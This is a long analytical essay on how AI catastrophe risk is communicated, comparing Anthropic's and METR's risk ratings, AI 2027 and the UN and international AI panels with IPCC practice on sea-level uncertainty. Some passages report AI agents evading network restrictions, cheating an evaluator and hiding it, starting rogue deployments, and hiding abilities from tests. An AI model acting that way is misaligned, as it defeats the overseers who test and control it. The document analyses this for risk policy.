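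Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated four kinds of catastrophic risk.

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

The summary attaches no figures to these ratings, so a reader cannot tell whether the second risk is meant to be negligible or whether somebody simply left out the phrase. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support the second rating. Without a definition, agreement or disagreement about the word does not show whether METR and Anthropic have similar probabilities in mind. METR (2026) had earlier accepted "very low but not negligible" as the rating for sabotage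 by Claude Opus 4.6, despite objecting to parts of the reasoning. That agreement would be more informative if both organisations had stated a range.

The missing figures matter because Anthropic draws a conclusion that depends on them. After describing all four risks as low, the company says that its AI development so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test". If the catastrophe were extinction, valued at the earlier figure of $80 quadrillion, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would be an expected loss of $8 trillion, and a risk of 1 in a million would be $80 billion. Many people would call both risks "very low". Whether the benefits exceed the expected loss could easily depend on which one Anthropic means.

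The difference between "low" and "very low" has also shifted. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) called the same risk "low" in its summary and "very low" later on. The two ratings are consistent if "low" includes "very low", as "unlikely" includes "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. But in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By then "low" clearly excluded "very low", although METR had used both terms for the same risk ten months earlier. Most of the coverage led with the change in rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

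The change may reflect doubt more than evidence of greater danger. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs about AI, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report argued that the main risks were very low but rated them "low" because of increased uncertainty. Mowshowitz agreed with the higher rating. It is defensible because, as Ord and colleagues showed, even a small chance that an argument is wrong can raise a very low estimate many times over. With figures, readers could have seen whether Anthropic had changed its estimate of the danger or its trust in the argument. A single word cannot express both, which is why the IPCC separates likelihood from confidence.

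Outside researchers have tried to supply the missing numbers, suggesting ceilings for the existential risk from a company such as 2% for "low" and perhaps 0.25% for "very low". The IPCC's "very unlikely" goes up to 10%, 40 times the ceiling for "very low", so a reader who knows the climate terms could badly misjudge the AI ones.

Independent evaluators also use undefined words. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. One reader could take "plausibly" to mean that METR could not rule this out, and another that it was more likely than not.

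The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, wants developers to give figures. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) invited companies that consider the chance of catastrophe acceptably low to quantify that belief and open it to criticism. It also predicted that such beliefs would prove poorly justified. Companies may prefer words partly because a poorly justified estimate is then harder to criticise, since nobody can show that "very low" was wrong by a factor of ten.

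Words without figures also make it hard to compare a company's reports with what its staff say. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. His estimate can be consistent with the company's rating of "low", although the two seem to contradict each other, because the August report covers only the models Anthropic had at the time, while Hubinger's figure includes systems that nobody has built yet. If Anthropic published one range for its existing models and another for the models it expects to build, people could see how much of the danger it thinks lies ahead.

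### Five ways to write 1%

Suppose a panel gives a median probability of 1% that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and most members' answers lie between 0.1% and 10%. The panel could report this in at least five ways.

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Word | Such a catastrophe is very unlikely by 2050. |
| Percentage | There is a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. |
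| Frequency | In 1 out of 100 futures like ours, such a catastrophe happens by 2050. |
| Range | The chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 is between 0.1% and 10%. |
| Comparison | The chance is about the same as an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road crash. |

Suppose a panel estimates a 1% chance of AI catastrophe and calls it "very unlikely". The phrase draws readers' attention to reasons why the catastrophe won't happen. Even readers who know the IPCC's definition learn only that the chance is at most 10%. Another panel with the same estimate might write "exceptionally unlikely", because the IPCC uses that term for chances of at most 1%, and people would think the two panels disagreed.

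The percentage is the only one of the five that readers can put straight into a calculation or compare with a threshold. But it can suggest more precision than the panel has, and some people will treat 1% as zero. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider stating both the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. The panel could therefore add that there is a 99% chance that the catastrophe will not happen.

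Stating a probability as a frequency makes people picture actual cases. In an experiment published in 2000, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When the clinicians read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. Giving the probability of AI catastrophe as a number of futures out of 100 would also make the estimate more vivid, but because futures can't be counted as patients can, it would make a degree of belief look like an observed frequency.

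The range reflects the panel's disagreement, but it leaves readers to choose a number within it. Someone who takes the ordinary midpoint of 0.1% and 10% gets about 5%, five times the panel's median. The midpoint in terms of ratios is 1%, which is ten times the lower end and a tenth of the upper end, but few people would calculate it that way. Journalists may report only "up to 10%". The panel also needs to explain whether the range shows differences between members or each member's own uncertainty.

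The comparison with driving is roughly accurate but quite misleading. Most people accept the risk of driving, so the comparison makes the catastrophe sound acceptable too, although road crashes never kill hundreds of millions of people at once. The panel could also make the same 1% sound alarming by saying that the expected number of deaths is at least 8 million, or nearly seven years of the world's road deaths. If people need help picturing 1%, drawing the one red ball from a bag of 100 is a safer comparison, because people have no feelings about the ball that could affect how they see the catastrophe.

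The panel would do best to give the percentage with the range: "Our median estimate is a 1% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and a 99% chance that it will not. Most members' estimates were between 0.1% and 10%." If an editor insists on a word, "a small chance" can follow the figure.

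## Reporting an outcome whose probability is unknown

Experts sometimes cannot agree on even a wide range for a probability. The IPCC has faced this problem for decades in projecting sea level, because nobody knows how fast the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets could slide into the sea. In 2007 it left out the part of the rise it could not estimate, and many readers took the remaining figures as projections of the total rise.

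### The missing ice in AR4

Ice sheets lose ice by melting at the surface and by flowing into the sea. In 2007, models could estimate the melting but not changes in the flow. Glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had recently sped up, and no model had predicted it.

The IPCC (2007) projected a sea level rise of 18–38 cm by the 2090s under its lowest emissions scenario and 26–59 cm under its highest. These ranges assume that ice keeps flowing into the sea at the rate of 1993–2003. In a column heading of the table for policymakers, the IPCC noted that they excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In the accompanying text, it added that the upper limits would be 10–20 cm higher if the flow sped up in proportion to warming. It said that even larger values were possible, but that it understood too little to judge how likely they were.

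Newspapers then reported that the IPCC had cut its worst case from 88 cm to 59 cm. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in the German delegation that helped approve the summary, explained on the blog RealClimate (2007) why this was wrong. The 88 cm came from the third assessment report of 2001 and included an allowance for uncertainty about ice, which the 59 cm did not. Compared on the same basis, the two projections were about the same. The behaviour of the ice had become more uncertain since 2001, so the IPCC moved it out of the range and into the text. This helped to lower the top of the range, although the added uncertainty should have widened it.

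Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that policymakers fix on published numbers and lose sight of extreme possibilities. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 m, yet the IPCC's summary for policymakers did not mention it. Where the models failed, the IPCC could have used past observations or expert elicitation.

*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to *Science*, accused the critics of several misleading statements and pointed to the caveats in the summary's text. In *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered that "numbers are powerful" and that readers often ignore qualifications. People were already citing the 59 cm figure without the caveats.

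The IPCC had a good reason for not giving a probability. Its volume on impacts said that the unpredicted acceleration showed the ice-sheet models to be inadequate, leaving "no generally agreed basis for projection". O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed people involved and found that new data were only part of the explanation. The way the IPCC had chosen and organised its writing teams also made agreement harder. Extracts from their paper in Curry (2012), *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, suggest that the IPCC's writers could have published the whole range of possible numbers and said that they disagreed about it, as their colleagues did for climate sensitivity.

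The defenders were right that the probability was unknown, but the table was unclear, as the critics said. It included a small, guessed amount for ice flow (about 3 cm under the highest emissions) and left out any change in that flow, so readers could not easily tell what the total covered. Rahmstorf's delegation had proposed removing ice flow from the table but found no support, partly because the ranges could not be recalculated quickly. It would have been better still to add a separate row for faster ice flow, listing a possible 10–20 cm or more with a note that the probability was unknown.

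### What later reports changed

*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how the IPCC's treatment of ice developed. The ranges below are not strictly comparable, because they represent different probabilities and AR4's range ends in the 2090s.

| Report | Top of main range | Rapid loss of Antarctic ice this century |
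|---|---|---|
| Third report (2001) | 88 cm | Very unlikely, so left out |
| AR4 (2007) | 59 cm | Left out, likelihood not assessed |
| AR5 (2013) | 98 cm | Could add several tenths of a metre |
| Special report on the ocean (2019) | 110 cm | Could push the rise above the range |
| AR6 (2021) | 101 cm | Separate projection, approaching 2 m |

AR5 repeated its caveat about Antarctica in the text and the tables, but the caveat had little effect. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used AR5's figures without help from an IPCC author. AR5 gave its "likely" sea-level range about a two-thirds chance of containing the true rise. None of the five assessments used it that way, and four treated it as a 90% range. That mistake cuts the implied chance of exceeding the top of the range from about 17% to 5%. Four of the five considered extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one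 gave the IPCC's caveat as a reason. Five is a small sample, but the assessments were written by professionals whose job was to interpret these figures.

The 2019 report defined its "likely" range as exactly the 17th to the 83rd percentile. It said this range may be enough for people planning something they can easily change later, but that those deciding on critical infrastructure should also consider values above it.

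AR6 uses several probability distributions, based on different ways of modelling the ice, and reports the outer limits of the group. For example, if one method gives a 17% chance of more than 80 cm and another gives a 17% chance of more than 100 cm, the group's upper limit is 100 cm. AR6 has two such groups. The medium-confidence group covers processes that the main ice-sheet models represent. The low-confidence group adds the ice-sheet specialists' judgements and the ice-cliff model mentioned earlier. The summary for governments shows the low-confidence group's upper limit as a dashed curve, far above the likely ranges on the same chart.

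This is a clear improvement on AR4, because anyone who copies the chart copies the warning too. Kopp and colleagues, several of whom worked on AR6, say researchers still need to test whether people will use the chart correctly. It also has a serious gap, because AR6 gave low-confidence projections only for low and very high emissions. Planners have nothing comparable for the paths in between, where current policies lead.

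Anyone estimating AI risk could easily repeat AR4's mistake. Suppose a company identifies five ways its system could cause a catastrophe, estimates a total risk of 0.2% from four of them, and doesn't know how to estimate the fifth. If it publishes 0.2% and mentions the fifth in a footnote, people will quote 0.2% as the risk. The company should put the fifth in the same table as the other four, marked "unknown", and avoid giving a total.

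### Whether ice cliffs collapse

Floating shelves of ice hold back the glaciers behind them. If a shelf breaks up, it may expose a cliff too tall to support its own weight, which collapses and exposes another cliff behind it. Researchers disagree about whether this would happen on a large scale. Under very high emissions, AR6's projections that include ice-cliff collapse give 9.5–16.2 m of sea level rise by 2300, while those from other methods give 1.7–6.3 m.

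Researchers have looked for evidence in the last interglacial, about 120,000 years ago, when the polar regions were warmer than today and the sea was at least 6 m higher. *Early Last Interglacial ocean warming drove substantial ice mass loss from Antarctica*, a 2020 study, inferred that the West Antarctic ice sheet was lost and that Antarctica may have added several metres to sea level. A year later, *Decadal-scale onset and termination of Antarctic ice-mass loss during the last deglaciation* used traces left by icebergs to argue that ice loss can start within a decade or two. These studies suggest that Antarctic ice loss can be large and can begin quickly, but neither shows that collapsing cliffs caused it.

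Other evidence suggests a more stable ice sheet. In January 2025, *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial* reported that one of the large ice shelves beside West Antarctica lasted through the same warm period, which is evidence against a complete collapse. The study also notes that the model with ice-cliff collapse produces 5 m of sea level rise from Antarctica by 2200, while most others produce a few tens of centimetres.

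Researchers are now more confident about the Antarctic ice sheet's distant future than about its changes this century. *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties in the future evolution of the Antarctic ice sheet*, published in December 2025, combined two ice-sheet models and found that very strong warming would make the eventual collapse of West Antarctica's ice virtually certain. The timing is still uncertain, so a city planning for 2100 has no well-supported probability for 2 m of sea-level rise by then.

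### From "low likelihood" to "high impact potential"

AR6 called its dashed curve a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline. The panel uses that label for outcomes whose probability is either low or not well known. Both apply to this curve, because it assumes very high emissions, which are improbable, and ice behaviour whose probability is unknown. Someone who sees only the label will probably assume that scientists have studied the ice and found rapid loss unlikely.

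In November 2025 the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research, held a workshop with the IPCC in Paris. The workshop report, WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), came out in July. Participants agreed that "low likelihood" gives the wrong impression that the IPCC has assessed the likelihood and found it to be low. They proposed the term "high impact potential" events, for events whose probability is not well known but whose effects would be severe on a large scale. They wanted wording that implied no probability at all. (They shortened it to "HIP events", because "HIPE" would have caused problems of its own.)

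This is a recommendation for AR7, and the IPCC has not adopted it. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not reflect the IPCC's views and that the IPCC has not reviewed it. AR7's chapter on the subject still has "low-likelihood high impact events" in its title.

The new name should be adopted because it would separate outcomes that scientists have good reason to think improbable from outcomes they cannot assess, and planners should treat these differently. But the name would not help planners decide how worried to be about these outcomes, and participants listed "How likely are they to happen?" among the big unanswered questions.

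The old label, "low-likelihood, high-impact", would be even more misleading for AI, because it suggests that somebody has established that human extinction by AI is unlikely, and nobody has. "High impact potential" avoids that error, but outside climate science it sounds like praise. "A catastrophe whose probability is unknown" is longer but much clearer.

### What a storyline adds

A storyline is a physically or causally consistent account of how an outcome could unfold, with no probability assigned. In AR6's storyline for sea level, the world warms strongly and Antarctica's floating ice shelves break up earlier than projected. The ice behind them then retreats abruptly around much of the continent, while Greenland loses ice faster than projected. Together these changes add more than a metre to sea level by 2100.

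If a port authority knew only that this outcome had a 2% chance, it would know how much to worry but little about what to do. With the storyline, it can see which events would make the rest more likely. It can also monitor the ice shelves, because they break up before the sea rises quickly. Engineers can use the storyline to test whether a flood barrier would hold back the water. Britain's 2009 assessment used a high-end sea-level scenario for contingency planning and for deciding what to monitor.

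*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) points out that it is often hard to tell whether a storyline is internally consistent, or whether a set of storylines covers everything that could plausibly happen. When the IPCC built emissions scenarios from storylines in 2000, modellers therefore translated each storyline into numbers, which exposed some inconsistencies. These scenarios, like later emissions scenarios, had no probabilities, partly because people may respond to a forecast by changing what they do.

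### Planning without a probability

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities. Policymakers usually predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. Planners facing deep uncertainty can instead test each plan against many possible futures, look for a plan that does reasonably well in all of them, and decide in advance what would make them change it. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used such a method for the Colorado River, and the Dutch government uses one for flooding.

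Suppose a city must choose a sea wall. The table shows the cost of each wall plus any flood damage.

| Plan | Sea rises 0.6 m | Sea rises 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | $1 billion | $21 billion |
| High wall | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Low wall built so that it can be raised | $2 billion | $7 billion |

The third plan is never the cheapest, but it costs at most $1 billion more than the cheapest, whereas the low wall could cost $15 billion more and the high wall $5 billion more. The third plan also has the lowest expected cost for any probability of a 2 m rise between about 7% and 80%, so experts whose estimates differ widely within that range can still agree on it.

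Probability still matters. If the chance of a 2 m rise were 1%, the ordinary low wall would have the lowest expected cost. Planning for deep uncertainty lets people work with less precise probabilities, but someone still has to judge which futures are plausible enough to include.

A sea wall designed to be raised later works only because the sea rises over decades and tide gauges record the rise. A government could prepare for AI in a similar way by acquiring now the legal powers and technical means to halt the training of a dangerous model, and using them only if tests showed that models could copy themselves and resist being shut down. Preparing would cost far less than an immediate ban, and people with very different estimates of the risk could support it.

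But the warning might not come in time. A model that recognised tests could hide the ability being tested, and dangerous abilities might appear within months of each other. A government relying on such a plan would need to set the trigger well short of the point of danger and practise using its powers beforehand. People who think AI could become uncontrollable without visible warning have reason to want restrictions sooner, because the plan would not protect against that outcome.

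### AI 2027 as a storyline

The best-known storyline about AI is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025). It follows a fictional company whose AI systems automate programming and then AI research, and become far more capable than people during 2027. In one ending, "race", the AI systems take over and kill humanity, and in the other, "slowdown", people keep control. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said on the podcast AXRP that he and his colleagues had found no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

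A scenario can show how a company might come to rely on systems it does not understand, and at which points somebody could have stopped. Readers who disagree can say which step they find implausible, which they cannot do with a p(doom) of 20%.

Many readers took AI 2027 as a prediction that everything it describes would happen in 2027. AI 2027 calls its scenario "one of many possible futures", but also a "best guess", and states that "Our goal is predictive accuracy". It was partly meant as a forecast and has a year in its title, so readers were not careless to treat it as one.

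In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note clarifying that, when the scenario was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the arrival of AI with human-level general abilities, but their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can differ greatly from the median. Suppose someone gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the remaining 45% to later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but it has an 80% chance of being wrong, and the median is 2029.

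In January 2026, after AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that some articles compared the project's old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. It also admits that the project had not reported the old medians very prominently.

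Their forecasts then became earlier again, closer to the scenario's dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November its authors all thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They had just seen METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. If that is right, they calculate that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

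Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked the scenario against events, which is rarely done for storylines. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Such checks are valuable, but they test only the scenario's predictions about AI progress, not whether the systems would then turn on people. A delay of several years would not make the "race" ending less plausible once such systems existed.

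### Why detail makes a story convincing

Adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, because whenever the detailed story comes true, the story without the detail does too. Yet people often judge the more detailed story to be more probable. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to estimate the chance that, within a year, a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. The typical answer was 2.2%. Other students, asked about an earthquake in California causing such a flood, typically answered 3.1%, although any flood they were asked about would also be a flood in North America.

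The earthquake supplies a cause, which makes the flood easier to imagine. AI Impacts found a similar effect when its question about extinction mentioned losing control of AI. A long scenario supplies a cause for every event in it, so each step seems to follow from the one before. But if a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has only an 11% chance.

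Critics can make the opposite mistake by concluding that AI is unlikely to escape human control because *AI 2027* is very unlikely to come true in detail. AI could escape control in many other ways. If twenty mutually exclusive stories of how it might happen each had a 1% chance, the chance that one of them would come true would be 20%. Nobody can list all the stories, so the overall risk can't be estimated by adding up their probabilities.

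### Labelling a storyline

Readers ignored AR4's caveats even when the caveats were close to the numbers, so a storyline's label has to be in the parts people copy and share. The title should describe the event and contain no year. Every chart and video should carry a sentence such as "One way people could lose control of AI, with invented dates." The opening should state the main assumptions, for example that no government slows AI development, and say whether anybody has estimated the probability of the outcome. If someone has, the opening should present that figure as the probability of the outcome in general, because readers will otherwise take it as the probability of the story.

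An AI storyline should also mark which steps rest on evidence and which were invented to keep the plot moving. In a climate storyline, physics limits how the ice can behave. An AI storyline depends much more on guesses about what companies, governments and AI systems would decide, and smooth writing hides how weak some of these guesses are. A second storyline with a different cause of disaster would help more than a second ending, since the two endings of *AI 2027* start from roughly the same premises.

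This kind of label would not have been honest for *AI 2027*, which tried to predict events. Authors with that aim should publish two documents, a storyline and a forecast. The storyline can have as much detail as it needs and no real dates. The forecast can give the probability of each milestone by each year, with the median beside the most likely year, so that revising the dates does not look like a retreat from the warning.

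## Choosing who assesses and issues the estimate

Governments find it harder to dismiss an estimate they helped to produce, but their involvement also gives them chances to weaken it. The IPCC gives governments a large role at the beginning and end of each report, while the two main international assessments of AI risk give them a much smaller role.

### How an IPCC finding is made

Governments first agree on the outline of an IPCC report. They and other organisations then nominate experts, and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists elected by governments, picks the authors. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains that the Bureau looks for expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. The authors assess published research and settle disagreements by discussion rather than by vote. Outside experts comment on the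 first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. For AR6's volume on physical science, 234 authors dealt with about 78,000 comments.

Finally, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers by consensus, sentence by sentence. The authors are there to reject any wording that the chapters don't support. Delegates accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes the approval of AR6's first summary in 2021. Saudi Arabia objected to calling human influence on the climate system unequivocal, but accepted the word once the text referred to the atmosphere, ocean and land instead. It also preferred "main" to "dominant", arguing that "dominant" was not one of the IPCC's defined terms. Germany wanted stronger wording, and asked why the summary called it only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming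 more than the ocean when this could be stated as fact.

The main benefit of approval is that governments can't easily disown the text afterwards, though they sometimes try. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate talks "welcome" an IPCC report and would agree only to "note" it, although they had approved its summary two months earlier.

Government approval can delay a summary and remove content from it. In 2014 governments removed charts from AR5's summary on mitigation that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the charts stayed in the full report. Delegates can also gain by exploiting the IPCC's careful wording. According to *Uncertainty*, Saudi Arabia's demands for quantification slowed the 2021 meeting and cast doubt on statements that were hard to quantify. The chapter suggests that IPCC authors now use defined terms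 more often partly because they expect such demands.

Line-by-line approval would probably work worse for AI than for climate science. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so each of those governments could veto sentences about its own most valuable companies. A better arrangement would let governments comment publicly by a deadline and require them to explain any objections, but leave the final text to the authors.

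### Whether scientists underplay bad news

In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and dispassion tend to make climate scientists choose the less alarming of the predictions they could defend. Scientists damage their reputations more by predicting a disaster that doesn't happen than by underestimating one that does.

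As evidence, they cited predictions that had turned out too low. Satellites showed the sea rising by about 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's central projection from 2001 was less than 2 mm. Arctic summer sea ice had shrunk faster than nearly all models simulated. They also discussed the West Antarctic ice sheet, which three of the four had studied when they researched how AR4 treated sea level.

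Other predictions were too high. In 1990 the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing. The actual rate has been closer to 0.2°C, largely because greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the IPCC assumed. AR5 reported that 111 of 114 model runs showed more warming between 1998 and 2012 than was observed. In 2020 Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 past projections of global temperature and found that 14 were consistent with observations, once they allowed for differences between the assumed and actual factors driving the warming.

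"Least drama" therefore fairly describes how the IPCC has treated ice, but not how it has treated temperature. This is plausibly because authors have the most freedom to leave things out where models are weakest, so caution has the most influence there. If so, the bias would be worst for the outcomes that matter most in a catastrophe estimate.

AI experts may not share this bias, so raising their estimates to correct for it would be a mistake. A large share of people in the field are already worried, which could push the estimates up, while fear of looking foolish could hold them down. We can't tell which effect is larger because we have no record of predicted AI catastrophes to compare with actual ones.

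### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's most embarrassing mistake exaggerated a danger. AR4's volume on impacts claimed that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. It took the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had no good evidence for it. Reviewers queried the passage, but the authors did not follow up properly. The claim was in a chapter, not the summary for policymakers, so governments never went through it line by line.

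After the IPCC expressed regret in January 2010, the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the panel worked. The council judged the process successful overall but called for stronger checks that authors respond to reviewers and for a policy on conflicts of interest. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011.

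The review also devoted a chapter to uncertainty. The three working groups had each used a different approach in AR4. The council recommended that every group start by describing the amount of evidence and the degree of expert agreement, as the group on mitigation already did. The IPCC included this in its 2010 rules, which also require authors to keep a "traceable account" so that anyone can trace a statement in the summary to the evidence in a chapter.

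A traceable account would have made the weak source behind the 2035 date much easier to find, though it would not have made the date right. People who publish AI estimates could adopt this rule immediately. For example, a company that rates a risk "very low" could link the rating to each test and assumption behind it, and say which ones outsiders have checked.

### The International AI Safety Report

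Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, chairs it. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Specialists reviewed early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a combined draft.

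The government nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The contributors disagree widely about the risk. Hinton and Narayanan are both senior advisers, and Narayanan thinks governments should ignore probabilities of AI extinction. Narayanan's co-author Kapoor is in the writing group. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers, but nobody in the writing group is listed as working for these companies.

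According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely. That is accurate, but a minister can't tell from it whether the experts range from 1% to 5% or from nearly zero to nearly certain. The first edition, in 2025, was a little more informative, explaining that some experts found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe.

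The opening of the 2026 edition explains its scope and method but does not define a scale of likelihood terms. Its summary calls it "plausible" that AI progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. These three outcomes cannot all be likely, so "plausible" seems to mean only that the writers do not rule any of them out. Bengio and colleagues added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to this edition to make the range of outcomes more specific. They could do the same for catastrophe, giving forecasts from several groups and a grade for the evidence.

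### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, an investigative journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel covers only non-military AI, and the UN does not review or approve its findings.

The panel published its first report in July 2026 and describes the content as a "broad consensus", meaning that no member has to agree with every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). This makes agreement quicker than under the IPCC's approval process but hides who disagrees with what. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" is compatible with any probability above zero, and the panel does not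 define likelihood terms in its account of its method.

On 21 September the panel published a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised some systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel says on its web page that the brief does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel adds that it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

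According to the brief, some experts find human extinction plausible, others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and "no reliable estimate" is available. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this summary only looks neutral, because the panel uses it to justify concern about a contested risk. They would rather hold companies legally liable for careless testing, which requires no view about extinction. Liability is a good response to incidents like the one at OpenAI, but the brief notes that some losses would be too large for one company to cover, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

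The panel was right that no estimate is reliable, but it could still have reported the existing ones. Its July report gives economists' median forecast for productivity growth, 1.2% a year, and a figure of 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have much weaker support, and the panel could have said so when reporting them.

On the day the brief came out, a reporter asked panel members about recent warnings, including Jacob Coxon's, that AI could soon kill everyone. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people treat the risk either as certain doom or as nothing much. Bengio wanted a clear distinction between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate.

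None of the quoted remarks included a probability or a claim that extinction was unlikely. Yet the headline of a Chinese report by Chen (2026), *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, says UN experts refuted the AI "doomsday theory". Because the panel had published no estimate, people could read its members' comments on tone as a judgement about the risk.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
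| Writers | Experts chosen by the Bureau from nominees | Over 30 experts led by the chair | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
| Governments' role at the end | Approve the summary line by line | Their nominees give technical feedback | None |
| Main reports | Every five to eight years | Yearly | Yearly, with briefs in between |

Both AI bodies have more freedom than the IPCC, but governments have less reason to feel bound by their conclusions. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members.

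### A consensus process at NeurIPS

Bommasani, who also belongs to the AI Safety Report's writing group, separates three jobs: producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about what it means. In 2025 he argued that the AI Safety Report did the second job well and nobody did the third. He proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on the third, starting with pilot projects. NeurIPS had over 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, far more people than any expert panel could include, and its reputation might persuade governments.

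Like the IPCC, the conference would seek agreement through discussion and use standard terms for any remaining uncertainty. Bommasani does not expect AI researchers to agree on everything. He admits that the industry funds much of the conference and has a large presence there, but thinks NeurIPS could handle this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. That may be optimistic, because a reviewer can decline to review a colleague's paper, whereas a policy on advanced AI could affect the income of a large share of participants.

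NeurIPS would be a good place to seek agreement on technical questions, such as whether a test can detect a model that hides its abilities. It is less suitable for estimating the probability of extinction, which also depends on politics, economics and biology. Bommasani, writing before the UN panel existed, warns that parallel attempts at consensus can fragment opinion. NeurIPS might therefore do more good now by settling narrow technical questions for the panel to use.

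### When the people who warn have a stake

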